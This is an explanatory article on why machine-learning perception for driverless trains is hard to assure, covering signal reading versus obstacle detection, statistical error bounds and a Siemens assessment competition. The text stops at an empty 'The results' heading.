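# Machine-learning perception in open environments: why it is hard to assure in safety-critical transport

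## Simple and open-ended tasks, closed and open environments

Machine-learning perception uses trained models to extract facts about a vehicle's surroundings from camera images and other sensor data. Developers of trains, cars, aircraft and ships use it, or plan to use it, for work that a driver, pilot or lookout does by eye, such as reading signals or noticing a person in the way. A successful demonstration does not show that a model will fail rarely enough for people's lives to depend on it. How hard that is to show depends largely on the model's task and on how much control anyone has over the environment in which it operates.

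Suppose a driverless train has one forward-facing camera and runs on an ordinary line with coloured signal lights beside the track. Its software must use the same images to determine whether the next signal is red and whether anything is on the track. Each of these is a perception task, a question that a model must answer from sensor data. Reading the signal is a simple task because it has few possible answers and concerns a known target that engineers built to a standard pattern. Obstacle detection is an open-ended task because nobody can list everything that might turn up on the track.

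### How a trained detector works and how it fails

In conventional train-control software, engineers write the rules, and the safety argument rests on checking that the rules are complete and that the code implements them. *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, by Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues, explains from the standpoint of the French rail safety authority that this check is not enough for a trained model. A trained model's rules contain numerical parameters whose values no engineer chooses. In supervised learning, the usual method for images, developers collect pictures and label each with the right answer. A training program then runs the model on the pictures, compares each output with the label and adjusts the parameters when the two differ. In service, the model typically scores every possible answer for each new image, and the software reports a signal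 or an obstacle when its score passes a chosen threshold.

Boucault and colleagues trace wrong outputs to several causes. A model that reads signals has to separate pictures that show "proceed" from those that do not, and the chosen type of model may be unable to follow the boundary between them exactly. Training may also stop at parameter values that are better than their neighbours but not the best available. And the training pictures may leave out situations that the train will meet. Boucault and colleagues therefore see little prospect, for now, of formally proving that a model is accurate, and they expect safety arguments to rest partly on statistics.

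Statistical testing requires a representative sample, meaning test data drawn from the same mix of conditions that the system will meet in service. Railways find such data hard to collect. For *RailGoerl24*, a public set of training images, Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025) put amateur actors in front of a locomotive at a German test centre and labelled 33,556 appearances of a person in 12,205 images. They recorded everything on one day in April, with no night scenes, and for the actors' safety the locomotive always moved away from them. Trains in service approach people, at all hours and in all seasons. A difference between the conditions in the training or test data and those in service is called a distribution shift, and because of it the error rate may be higher in service than in testing.

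A detector can miss an obstacle that is there or raise a false alarm when there is none. A miss is usually the dangerous error. A false alarm usually only reduces availability, because the train brakes unnecessarily and runs late. With a lower detection threshold, the detector catches more obstacles but also stops the train more often for shadows.

False alarms can also reduce safety. Boucault and colleagues describe a camera system with six possible outputs: no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock and smoke. The train applies its emergency brakes for a human, animal, tree or rock, but accelerates to the highest permitted speed for smoke, to limit the danger from fire. Mistaking a tree for a rock therefore does not change the train's response, but mistaking smoke for a rock could stop the train in the smoke. Judging such a model requires knowing what the train does with each output as well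 as the model's overall accuracy.

### What it means to assure a system

The draft text of CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), the new edition of the European standard for safety-related signalling electronics, defines a hazard as a condition that can lead to an accident. One example is a train failing to register a red signal ahead. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, and safety is freedom from unacceptable risk. Someone must therefore decide how much risk is acceptable, usually by setting a tolerable failure rate, the highest rate of dangerous failures that a safety target allows. European railway law classes a failure as "improbable" at no more than 10⁻⁷ per operating hour and "highly improbable" at no more than 10⁻⁹ (European Commission, 2015). For one machine running continuously, 10⁻⁹ per hour means one failure in about 114,000 years.

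A safety integrity level (SIL) grades, from 1 to 4, how dependable a safety function must be. Railway-News' *What is Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?* gives on-board video surveillance as an example of SIL 1 and main-line signalling as an example of SIL 4. The standards align SIL 4 with a tolerable rate of between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ unsafe failures per hour, but the retired signalling engineer Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, calls the link equivocal. Engineers can calculate how often components wear out but not how often a design error will show up, so for design errors a SIL prescribes a careful development process instead of a number. Short looked for evidence that this process achieves the SIL 4 rate. Published figures for several types of SIL 4 equipment added up to some 710 million equipment-hours with no known accidents. He assumed one accident and calculated an upper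 bound of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour. That is reassuring for conventional signalling, but the evidence took decades of service to accumulate, and it covers accidents, not the more frequent unsafe failures that hurt nobody.

When a trained model misses a person, the failure is more like a design error than a worn component, because nothing has broken and the same image would produce the same miss again. There is no accepted method for matching evidence about such models to a safety integrity level (SIL). *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025), a talk on a German project for a driverless regional train, lists the lack of any rail safety standard for this kind of perception among the project's main difficulties.

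The project's target for obstacles takes another form, because regional trains rarely meet one. It is a probability of failure on demand, the share of real encounters in which the system fails to respond:

probability of failure on demand = 1 − recall, where recall = detected obstacles ÷ (detected obstacles + missed obstacles)

Zeller gives the target as about 1%, derived from the aim of matching a human driver's overall performance. Multiplying this by the number of encounters per hour gives an hourly rate. If, for illustration, a train met an obstacle once in 10,000 hours, missing 1% of them would mean one dangerous miss per million hours. If the same train met one red signal an hour and no other equipment would stop it, holding misses to 10⁻⁹ per hour would mean missing no more than one red signal in a billion. The simpler task can therefore require a much lower error rate per answer because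 it comes up so often.

CENELEC defines a safety case as a documented demonstration that a product complies with its safety requirements. More broadly, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The stated use includes the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the places, speeds, weather and light in which the designers intend the system to work. Boucault and colleagues call much the same thing the "area of use" and want the safety demonstration to guarantee that the system does not run outside it.

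### What makes a task simple

A task with few possible answers can still be open-ended. The question "is anything on the track?" has only two answers, but an unlimited variety of things can make the answer yes. Red signals of a given type, by contrast, are all built from the same drawings, so a tester can gather examples of that type and vary the conditions around them. Tagiew and colleagues tried to cover a realistic range of just one category, people, and their actors included children and the elderly, people with and without warning jackets, someone lying on the rails and someone in a kangaroo costume. Zeller's definitions are explicitly open-ended. Persons on the track "include, but are not limited to" workers, trespassers and playing children, and the same words introduce the list of heavy obstacles, which runs from trees and cars to floods and landslides.

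A signal also stands in a known position. With a digital map and an accurate fix of the train's location, the software can search only a small part of the image, and if it finds no signal where the map shows one, it can report an error. An obstacle may be anywhere in the danger zone, and on nearly every journey there is none, so an output with no obstacle doesn't reveal whether the software has missed one.

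Simple tasks often allow an independent check as well. On lines with the European Train Control System (ETCS), the train receives permission to proceed by data transmission and can compare it with what the camera shows, or do without the signal lights. The train receives no comparable message about a fallen tree, so a check on an obstacle detector has to come from more perception. The architecture Zeller presents pairs cameras with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and pairs trained detectors with conventional algorithms. This helps to the extent that the paired components do not fail together, as they might in heavy snow.

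Finally, the two tasks differ in whether they have a safe default. CENELEC calls a system fail-safe if it can enter or remain in a safe state when it fails. A train that cannot identify a signal can treat it as red and stop. Obstacle detection has no equally practical fallback. A train that stopped whenever a patch of ballast might contain an obstacle would make little progress, and in the smoke example stopping is the wrong response.

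Reading a signal is simple in its logic but can be hard for a camera. British drivers need to be able to see a signal for four to eight seconds before passing it. In *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation*, H, McD and colleagues (2025) calculate that at 125 miles per hour, or about 55 metres per second, this requires seeing it from 220 to 440 metres away. At that distance, a signal covers only a handful of pixels. They trained a detector on OSDaR23, an open rail dataset, and tested it on images of green signals taken from 400 metres, where it produced no valid detection. This was a minimal check using data that other researchers had collected mainly for finding obstacles and track, so the result is better evidence of a shortage of suitable images than of what a purpose-built reader could achieve.

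### What makes an environment open

In a closed environment, such as a fenced metro line in a tunnel, the operator controls who and what can enter, and often the lighting too. In an open environment, people, animals, objects, weather and light are outside the operator's control. Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues (2026), in *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation*, describe one such environment, a Czech regional line of about 20 kilometres where they are preparing to test driverless operation. These lines have no physical barrier alongside them, and road vehicles or animals can get onto the track at several unprotected level crossings.

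Uncontrolled entry mostly affects the open-ended task, since an animal on the line does not change the colour of a signal. Light and weather affect both tasks. Low sun can saturate a camera or reflect off an unlit lamp so that it looks lit, and fog reduces the contrast of both signals and people. Occlusion, where one object hides another, also affects both tasks. For example, a parked wagon can hide a person until they step out, and summer foliage can cover half a signal.

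Conditions also change after testing ends. Boucault and colleagues mention ageing sensors, a different tint in the windscreen in front of the camera, and a new housing design for signal lights. The first two could happen as easily in a sealed tunnel as on an open line, and the third changes the standardised target itself, so a closed environment slows change but does not prevent it.

An open environment differs from a closed one mainly because nobody can list all its conditions. The designers can write an operational design domain (ODD) that excludes dense fog, but fog may still come down while the train is running. One use of a runtime monitor, a separate check that runs alongside the model and can reject its output, is to detect such conditions. Out-of-distribution detection is a related method that flags inputs unlike those on which the developers trained the model. In one example from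 Zeller's project, it flagged a shopping cart, which the ODD did not include. An ODD describes the hazards that a given system can deal with. H and colleagues propose instead to describe the hazards that any system can expect in a given place, which they call an operational domain model. The operator has to use other means to cover the hazards that are in the operational domain model but not in the ODD.

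They justify doing this on railways by arguing that a line, though open, is well structured. Weather, light and stray obstacles vary, but the rails, signals and platforms stay where they are, so a safety analysis can proceed route by route, much as a driver learns a route before driving it. This is a good reason to distinguish openness from lack of structure. A weakly structured environment has few fixed rules, markings or layouts on which a perception system can rely. A main line is open but strongly structured, while an unmarked square that trams share with pedestrians and delivery vans is both open and weakly structured. Structure helps most with detecting the signal, because it fixes the signal's place and form, but helps little with detecting the cow beyond showing where the track is.

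### The driverless metro

Millions of people already ride in trains without drivers. To see why main-line trains are different, it helps to know the grades of automation (GoA), the scale railways use to describe how work is divided between staff and machines. *Automated metros*, from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), gives a tram in street traffic as an example of GoA 0, where the driver does everything on sight. At GoA 1 a driver still controls the speed, while the signalling system sets the route and keeps trains apart. At GoA 2 the system also accelerates and brakes. At GoA 3 there is no driver, but an attendant stays on board. At GoA 4 the train runs with no staff on board.

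The step that matters for perception is from GoA 2 to GoA 3, where the job of preventing collisions with obstacles and persons passes from staff to a technical system. This division comes from the table of grades in the European version of the international safety standard for automated urban lines, published by the Slovenian standards body SIST (2010).

That system need not be on the train or perceive anything. The safeguards in the standard include a segregated guideway, physical barriers along the track, enclosed platforms, locked doors at platform ends and devices that detect intruders. Under European regulation, a fence is a "barrier", a measure outside the system under assessment that makes a hazard less frequent or its consequences less severe. Inspectors can examine fences and platform doors by ordinary engineering methods, without estimating how often a model will fail to detect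 a child. Tagiew and colleagues, who cite the Nuremberg metro, note that people call such lines "horizontal lifts" and conclude that trains on them need no person detection or on-board computer vision.

Fully automatic metros don't need to read signals either. As Boucault and colleagues point out, they have run since the 1980s with special equipment for communication between train and track, so a train gets its instructions as data. Autonomous trains on existing lines would have to perform both perception tasks, because the hope is to run them without rebuilding the infrastructure.

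Not every automated line is fully sealed. The same standard also provides for open platforms with detection systems, for level crossings and for obstacle detection devices on the train, and it leaves the choice to a risk analysis of the particular line. It does not normally apply to intercity and main-line services. By 2023 there were 1,686 kilometres of GoA 4 line, according to Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030*. The safety record of those lines is mainly evidence about fences, platform doors and train control, and hardly any of it applies to a camera pointed down an open track. Gurnik and colleagues were still planning demonstrations on open track for 2026.

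### Task against environment

If the task cannot be removed, it falls somewhere in the following table. The examples are typical cases, and real systems can fall between cells.

| | Closed environment | Open environment |
|---|---|---|
| Simple task | A metro train reading a signal in a lit tunnel | A main-line train reading a signal in fog or low sun |
| Open-ended task | A tram finding staff and stray objects in a fenced depot | A regional train finding people, animals and vehicles on an unfenced line |

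Almost everyone would agree that the tunnel signal is the easiest of these to assure and the unfenced line the hardest. Zeller names obstacle detection in a natural environment as the key technical challenge of GoA 3 and 4. The other two cases are more informative because in each, either the task or the environment makes assurance easier while the other makes it harder.

Reading a main-line signal is a simple task in an open environment. Bad weather doesn't change the signal's mapped position or standard form, and the train can still stop when in doubt. But weather and light change every image that reaches the model, and a tolerable failure rate near 10⁻⁹ leaves almost no room for a rare combination of sun and dirt on the lens that makes the model read red as green. Detecting obstacles in a tram depot is a more open-ended task, but the environment is closed. The operator decides who comes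 in, can keep the lights on and can hold trams to walking pace, so that even a late detection leaves room to brake. The list of things that might lie on the rails is shorter there but still incomplete, and a fitter crouching half under a vehicle may not resemble anything in the training images.

The evidence therefore has to show whether a simple task stays easy to assure when its environment opens, and whether closing the environment makes an open-ended task assurable.

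## What statistical theory can prove about a classifier

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of answers, such as "red" or "green". Statisticians can use a classifier's test results to calculate an upper limit on its error rate. The calculation is the same whether the classifier is identifying a red signal or a cow on the track, but the limit is valid only under certain conditions, which are hard to meet in an open environment.

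### A test without errors

Suppose that a signal reader misreads a red signal with unknown probability p, and that engineers test it on n red signals, each chosen independently of the others. It reads any one of them correctly with probability 1 − p, and all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it makes no mistakes, the engineers can rule out every value of p that would have made such a clean result very unlikely. With 5% as the limit for "very unlikely", the largest value they cannot rule out is the solution of

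(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If a classifier makes no errors in n independent cases, its error rate is at most about 3/n, at 95% confidence. *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications* (Braband and Schäbe, 2022) applies the rule to railway classifiers that must decide without human help.

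To show that a reader misreads fewer than 1 in 1,000 red signals, engineers therefore need 3,000 cases without an error. For 1 in 1,000,000, they need 3 million. One error raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7. With no errors, requiring 99% confidence instead of 95% raises it to 4.6.

The 95% refers to the test procedure. A classifier whose true error rate is exactly 3/n will pass one such test in twenty by luck. A developer who tries twenty versions with that error rate should expect one to pass, so the pass shows very little about that version.

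Only cases in which the dangerous error could have happened count towards n. Green signals give no evidence about how often a reader misreads red ones, and empty track gives none about how often a detector misses people. The illustration above allowed the obstacle detector to miss 1% of obstacles and the signal reader to miss one red signal in a billion. The rule of three therefore requires 300 encounters with obstacles for the detector and 3 billion red signals for the reader. At one obstacle in 10,000 hours and one red signal an hour, the detector needs 3 million hours of running and the reader 3 billion. The signal reader is the harder case on sample size alone. Engineers can also shorten the wait for obstacles by staging them on a test track, although they then choose which obstacles are tested.

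The same arithmetic applies to hours in service. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, give 3 million failure-free hours as the minimum for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. The second figure is 3 divided by a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, and one machine would need some 34,000 years to reach it. Conventional signalling equipment has exceeded it, with the 710 million accident-free hours that Short collected. At 95% confidence, though, those hours support an upper bound of 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, three times the figure he calculated. Such a record is harder to build up for a trained model, because retraining changes its parameters and, strictly, restarts the count.

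### Bounds from learning theory

The rule of three applies to a finished classifier that engineers test on new cases. Statistical learning theory also deals with the cases used in training. This branch of mathematics began in Russia in the 1960s, and it asks when a rule inferred from examples will hold for new ones. A classifier's error rate on its own training examples usually looks too good, because the training program chose the parameters to make it small. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, two of the founders of the theory, found limits on how misleading it can be. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives their result in a general form, which amounts to this:

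R ≤ R_emp + c × √((d − ln δ) / n), with probability at least 1 − δ

Here R is the true error rate over all the inputs the classifier will receive, R_emp is the observed (empirical) error rate on the n examples, and δ is the accepted risk that the sample was misleading. If δ is 0.05, then −ln δ is about 3, which is the 3 in the rule of three. The constant c depends on the version of the theorem.

The remaining symbol, d, is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of points that models of that type can sort into two groups in every possible way. A cut-off on a single scale has a VC dimension of 1. A straight line in a plane has a VC dimension of 3, because three points can be placed so that a line can separate the red ones from the green ones however they are coloured. No arrangement of four points allows this. For neural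 networks, d generally grows with the number of adjustable parameters, which can be in the millions.

Because n is under a square root, making the second term ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many examples. If 10,000 examples leave a margin of 0.05 between observed and true error, a margin of 0.005 requires a million examples and a margin of 0.0005 requires 100 million. The bound never falls below the observed error rate, however large n becomes.

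With actual constants the figures are worse. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) writes out a bound first obtained by Vapnik, in which the margin is

2 × √(2 × (d × ln(2en/d) + ln(2/δ)) / n), where e ≈ 2.718

For a straight line in a plane, with 95% confidence and a margin of 1 in 1,000, the bound requires about 530 million examples. The number is so large because the bound has to hold for every possible environment and every line the training program might have chosen. Even so, one of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) objectives for machine learning is that applicants "should provide quantifiable generalization bounds". *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) quotes this objective together with a comment that such bounds are often too loose for large networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data.

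An assessor can remove d from the calculation by testing the finished classifier on examples that played no part in its training. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, then gives the number of independent cases needed for a margin ε:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses this formula for a camera system that warns pilots of "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. With a margin of 0.012 and δ = 0.001, the formula requires 26,393 independent samples. A margin one tenth as wide would require about 2.6 million.

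Establishing a margin of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence takes 1.8 million cases under Hoeffding's formula, but only 3,000 under the rule of three, which applies when a test produces no errors. Hoeffding's formula requires more because it also covers classifiers that are wrong half the time, whose results vary most from one sample to the next. A test without errors rules those classifiers out. Under the rule of three, a target ten times stricter requires only ten times as many cases. This large saving depends on the classifier making almost no errors in a very long test.

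Another option is to avoid sampling. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes neural networks that have a limited number of possible inputs and a formal source, such as a table, that gives the correct answer for each. Engineers check the network on every possible input, so they have nothing left to estimate. This cannot work for a camera, because a patch of just 10 by 10 pixels with 256 shades of grey has about 10²⁴⁰ possible versions, and no table lists the right answer for each.

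### Where the assumptions fail outdoors

A trained model that no longer learns always gives the same answer to the same image. Pai explains that the randomness in its errors comes from which images it receives. Its probability of failure is the combined frequency of all the images it gets wrong. An error rate therefore describes a model in a particular environment, and the same model will have a different rate on another line. Braband and Schäbe (2022) ask whether an operator may put a system into service when it is known to react wrongly to certain inputs, and suspect that some such errors will have to be tolerated.

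All the formulas above require independent cases, but consecutive camera frames closely resemble each other. At 25 frames a second, a train's camera records 100 to 200 frames of a signal that stays in view for four to eight seconds. A test set of 3,000 frames may therefore show only 15 to 30 signals. Treating each frame as an independent case would give an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the error rate, but 15 to 30 independent cases support a limit of only about 10 to 20%. Many of the signals may also have been filmed on the same misty morning, which reduces the number of independent cases further.

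Pai's example shows how much the failure rate can depend on whether errors are independent. His system reports a sign if it finds one in at least six of twelve successive images, and he allows the model to miss the sign in 10% of images. If the misses were independent, seven or more would occur together in about 5 out of 100,000 approaches, within the target of 20 in 100,000. That target is modest because the warning only backs up a pilot who is also looking for signs. But if the images were so alike that the model missed the sign in all twelve or in none, the system would fail in one approach out of ten, 2,000 times as often. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. He uses the calculation only to set requirements, and says that engineers must verify the system with realistic sequences. It is safest to count whole approaches instead of images. By the rule of three, demonstrating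 his target would then take 15,000 separate approaches without a failure.

The cases must also form a representative sample. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give drug discovery as a field where this fails, because chemists test only compounds they already think are promising. Pictures of actors taken on a test track on one April day have the same defect. In a closed depot, the operator could at least schedule test runs across the whole range of lighting and traffic. On an open line, recording everything that trains meet for a year avoids hand-picking, but the sample covers only that year's conditions, including its snowfall.

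Testing also requires the right answer for every case. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a test cannot confirm an error rate of 1 in a million without a separate check of the labels. It is more dangerous when the model and the person labelling the picture make the same mistake. In fog, both may miss a person on the track, and the test then records the miss as a correct "no obstacle".

Sometimes an image does not contain enough information to identify what it shows. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf use the example of guessing someone's sex from height. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, anyone guessing the sex of people that tall from height alone will be wrong at least 40% of the time. A camera can have the same problem when rain blurs a distant signal. More training images will not help then, but a better lens or a shorter distance may.

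Finally, the standard theory requires the mix of cases to stay the same from the test to the end of service. Braband and Schäbe list this among their minimum requirements: "the operating environment must not change". On an open line, the environment changes with the seasons, and over the years as trees grow and people put up buildings and lights. Pai proposes stating the period for which the mix is likely to remain stable and claiming an error rate only for that period. This is reasonable, but it limits how long engineers can accumulate evidence, and showing that an error rate is low takes a great deal of it.

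### Rare conditions

An average over all conditions can hide the one that matters. Suppose a line has clear weather 99% of the time and fog for the remaining 1%, and a model misses 1 target in 100,000 in clear weather and 1 in 100 in fog. Its true miss rate is the weighted average:

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011

This is about 1.1 in 10,000, eleven times the rate a test in clear weather would measure. Fog accounts for 91% of it, so further improvement in clear weather would barely lower it.

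A random sample would include fog in the right proportion, but that means only about 30 foggy cases in 3,000. The model would have about a 72% chance of completing the whole test without a miss. If it did, the engineers would correctly conclude that its overall miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, but passengers travelling in fog would still depend on a model that misses 1 in 100 targets.

The engineers can test the model separately in fog. To bring the overall rate down to 2 in 100,000, they would have to reduce misses in fog to 1 in 1,000 and confirm this with 3,000 independent foggy cases. Alternatively, they can exclude fog from the operational design domain and add a runtime monitor that stops the model from operating in it. A monitor that recognises 90% of fog would also bring the overall rate to about 2 in 100,000, and by the rule of three, 30 independent foggy periods without a failure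 are enough to show that it recognises that much. The smaller test makes the monitor attractive, provided that the model performs no worse in the fog the monitor misses than in the fog it catches.

The weights of the different conditions can shift too. On a line through a river valley that has fog 5% of the time, the same model, unchanged, would miss about 5 targets in 10,000.

### Combinations of conditions

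The fog example had one condition with two levels. Suppose engineers list six conditions (weather, height of the sun, distance, background, dirt on the lens and the share of the target that is hidden) and divide each into four levels. This gives 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 for every combination takes 3,000 cases per combination, or 12.3 million in all. A seventh condition with four levels would raise the total to 49 million.

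Estimating the average error rate takes only 3,000 random cases. The larger number is needed for a guarantee that holds under every combination of conditions. That guarantee matters most when engineers don't know how often each combination occurs, or when a train can spend a whole evening in the worst one.

Other methods cover the combinations with less effort, but each relies on its own assumption. Testers of ordinary software often cover every pair of levels instead of every full combination, which here would take a few dozen settings. That is enough if every failure comes from a single condition or from two acting together. It would miss a fault that appears only with low sun, a dirty lens and a partly hidden lamp. Braband and Schäbe suggest taking recorded sensor data apart and recombining the pieces into new cases. They warn that resampling the original recordings adds cases but no new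 information.

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, study obstacle detection for driverless freight trains. They analyse the trained network and sort images into classes according to how its layers process them. They then use statistical tests over these classes to estimate the remaining error probability, with a confidence limit. They aim to show that the tests have exercised the network's own structure thoroughly, which testing against a list of weather conditions cannot show. An error rate for service still depends on how often each class of image will occur on the line, which cannot be determined from the network's structure.

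### Scenes of a new kind

Both calculations so far assume that someone has listed the conditions. On an open line there will also be scenes that nobody thought of, and a method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives an estimate of how often they will occur. Suppose that engineers sort 10,000 independently recorded scenes into kinds, and that 40 kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next scene belongs to a kind not yet seen is

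number of kinds seen once ÷ number of scenes = 40 ÷ 10,000 = 0.4%

We can see why by setting aside each recorded scene in turn and checking whether any other scene is of the same kind. Of the 10,000 scenes, 40 have no match, so 40 in 10,000 is a fair guess at how often a further scene will be of a new kind.

At that rate, one scene in every 250 would be of a new kind. If the model failed on only a tenth of those scenes, they would add 4 in 10,000 to its error rate. To reduce the share of new kinds to 1 in a million, engineers would need a collection in which no more than one scene in a million was the only one of its kind.

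The estimate does not show what the new scenes will contain, and it varies by chance, since another sample might have had 30 or 50 single scenes. It also depends on what counts as a kind. A llama on the track is new if each species is a kind, but not if all animals are one kind. The kinds should reflect differences that affect how the model performs, and engineers may not know those differences until the model has failed. Still, the method measures how open-ended a task is, using only counts that careful data collectors already have.

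### What a simple task saves

The rule of three applies however simple the task, so showing that an error rate is below 1 in a million takes 3 million cases without an error. Fog is also just as common, so the fog calculation is the same for reading a signal as for detecting a cow. But if fog mostly makes a signal reader give no answer, the train stops as a precaution, and fog then causes delays but seldom dangerous errors.

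The saving is large for new kinds of scene, because no new kind of signal should appear unless the railway installs one. New surroundings will still appear, such as a red advertising sign behind a green signal.

Labels are also easier to obtain for signals than for obstacles. Signalling equipment can log which colour each signal was showing, and engineers can compare that log with the pictures, even those too foggy for a person to make out the colour. For obstacles, engineers have such a record only when they placed the obstacle themselves.

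Some combinations also disappear. If a map and a standard design keep two of the six conditions roughly constant, such as the background and how much of the target is hidden, 256 combinations remain and the total falls from 12.3 million cases to 768,000. This stays true only if the railway keeps vegetation clear of its signals. Light, weather, distance and dirt still combine as before.

A simple task may also allow a simpler type of model. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) explains that a lower VC dimension gives a stronger guarantee from the same number of examples. But a model can be too simple. Braband and Schäbe's 2020 paper cites a theorem that even a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough nodes. Adding nodes, however, generally raises the VC dimension and therefore the number of examples needed. An assessor who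 relies on fresh test cases gains nothing directly from a low VC dimension, since it does not appear in the calculation for such tests. The benefit of a small model is more that the assessor can examine it and understand why it decides as it does.

### Modelling how the data arise

Braband and Schäbe accept that testing alone can support only low safety integrity levels. For higher levels, they argue that engineers should build a mathematical model of how the data arise and derive the error rate from it. They quote the computer scientist Judea Pearl on the need to "formulate a model of the process that generates the data". Safety engineers already do this in other fields, such as when they calculate how often a data link will corrupt a message.

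Their 2020 paper works through a deliberately small example. A classifier has to sort objects into "left" and "right" from a single measured number. In each group the number follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation σ. The classifier answers "left" up to a cut-off z and "right" above it. The probability that it takes a "left" object for a "right" one is then

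α = 1 − Φ((z − m) / σ)

where m and σ belong to the "left" group and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. In practice, engineers have to estimate m and σ from a sample. Braband and Schäbe replace each estimate with the least favourable value that the sample still allows, and let γ be the probability that the true value is worse even than that. With two estimated values, the total to set against the safety target is α + 2γ. For SIL 1 the standard they use allows a probability of failure on demand of 0.1. They give half of this to the hardware and split the other half into α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125. For SIL 4 the whole allowance is 0.0001.

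The same method shows how much data such a model can save. Suppose the number is a colour reading from a red signal, and the cut-off for "green" lies five standard deviations from the average red reading. If the bell curve is right, a red signal's reading crosses the cut-off about 3 times in 10 million. With 10,000 measured signals and γ set at 1 in 4 million, α + 2γ is about 1.4 in a million. Supporting the same figure with the rule of three would take over 2 million clean tests.

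The saving depends entirely on the assumption that the bell curve keeps the same shape far beyond the readings anyone has taken. If the sun shines straight into the lamp and washes out its colour for 1 red signal in 100,000, and the classifier reads half of these as green, that adds 5 errors in a million, more than three times the total the engineers had calculated. About nine times out of ten, their 10,000 measurements would have included no such case, and the bell curve would then have fitted well.

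Braband and Schäbe recognise that a wrong model can appear to fit the data. They reproduce four small data sets, constructed by the statistician Francis Anscombe in 1973, that agree in all the usual summary figures but have plainly different shapes. They also require some means of detecting outliers, and say that engineers would have to justify using the bell curve in any real application. Outdoors, the bell curve is hardest to justify for rare cases, because they often have a different cause from the common ones. Glare, for example, is a separate process from ordinary variation in colour and needs its own part in the model.

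For a signal, engineers can supply some of those parts. They know the lamp's colour and brightness, they can calculate where the sun will stand at any time, and they know that in uniform fog, light weakens by a constant fraction with every metre. Braband and Schäbe likewise expect a proof to be easier where physics gives the data a structure, as with sensor readings. Such a model could greatly reduce the testing needed for fog or distance. It would help much less with a cracked lens or a reflection from a passing lorry, and someone would still have to check it against real pictures. For obstacles, engineers can use geometry to predict how many pixels a person will fill at 300 metres, but no physical law gives the probability that a sofa will be lying on the track or describes everything that might be lying there.

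Where no adequate model exists, Braband and Schäbe leave two options. Either the trained model performs no safety function, or a simpler conventional system checks every dangerous decision and can block it. Railways still mostly take the first option. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom, reports that the industry currently uses AI only where safety does not depend on it.

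Braband and Schäbe also proposed a test of whether a full safety argument is possible at all. In their test problem, an unknown process produces points in a plane, and each point belongs to one of two classes. They asked what checkable assumptions would make a safety case possible for a classifier of these points. They reasoned that if nobody can make a safety case for this problem, at least some types of trained model should not be used in safety-related work. A student competition later took up the problem.

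## A competition on the simplest case: red or green, with ideal data

Siemens Mobility, the train manufacturer where Braband works, turned the test problem into a competition called the AI Dependability Assessment Student's Challenge, which ran from 15 February to 16 July 2021. The call for entries, *Artificial Intelligence Dependability Assessment* (2021), notes that no machine-learning application had yet been certified to make safety decisions on its own.

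The competition works as an experiment because the organisers removed almost everything that makes an environment open. If weather, strange objects and poor data were the only obstacles to a safety argument, a good team should have been able to make that argument here.

### The rules

Siemens described the task as a game between an assessor and a safety expert. The assessor marks out a region inside a square with sides of length 1. Points inside the region are red and all others are green. The assessor also decides how likely points are to fall in each part of the square, draws points at random accordingly, and gives them to the expert with their colours. The expert sees only these points. She trains a classifier on them and must then give an upper limit on the probability that it will misclassify the next point, and justify that limit well enough for people's lives to depend on it.

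The two coordinates of each point stand for sensor data that earlier processing has reduced to two numbers. Mistaking a red point for green is the dangerous error, equivalent to driving past a red signal, while mistaking green for red only causes a delay. The target was at most 1 dangerous error in 1,000, which is a million times less strict than the one red signal in a billion in the earlier illustration.

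Every label was correct, and the two colours did not overlap, so a perfect classifier was possible in principle. The points were independent of each other, and the test points came from the same distribution as the training points. No railway can guarantee all these conditions for images taken from a moving train.

Teams of up to three students received three data sets that differed in size, in the shape of the red region and in how the points were spread. The smallest set had 1,000 points. Published sources give either 10,000 or 50,000 for the largest, and its size is not in the official rules. Each team had to submit up to ten pages that described its model, listed its assumptions and how to check them, justified an error limit for each data set and outlined how the method would extend to more than two dimensions. A person can often see the pattern at a glance, so finding it was not the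 challenge. Teams that reached the second phase also had to colour new, unlabelled points, and the organisers compared the results with the teams' predictions.

### The results

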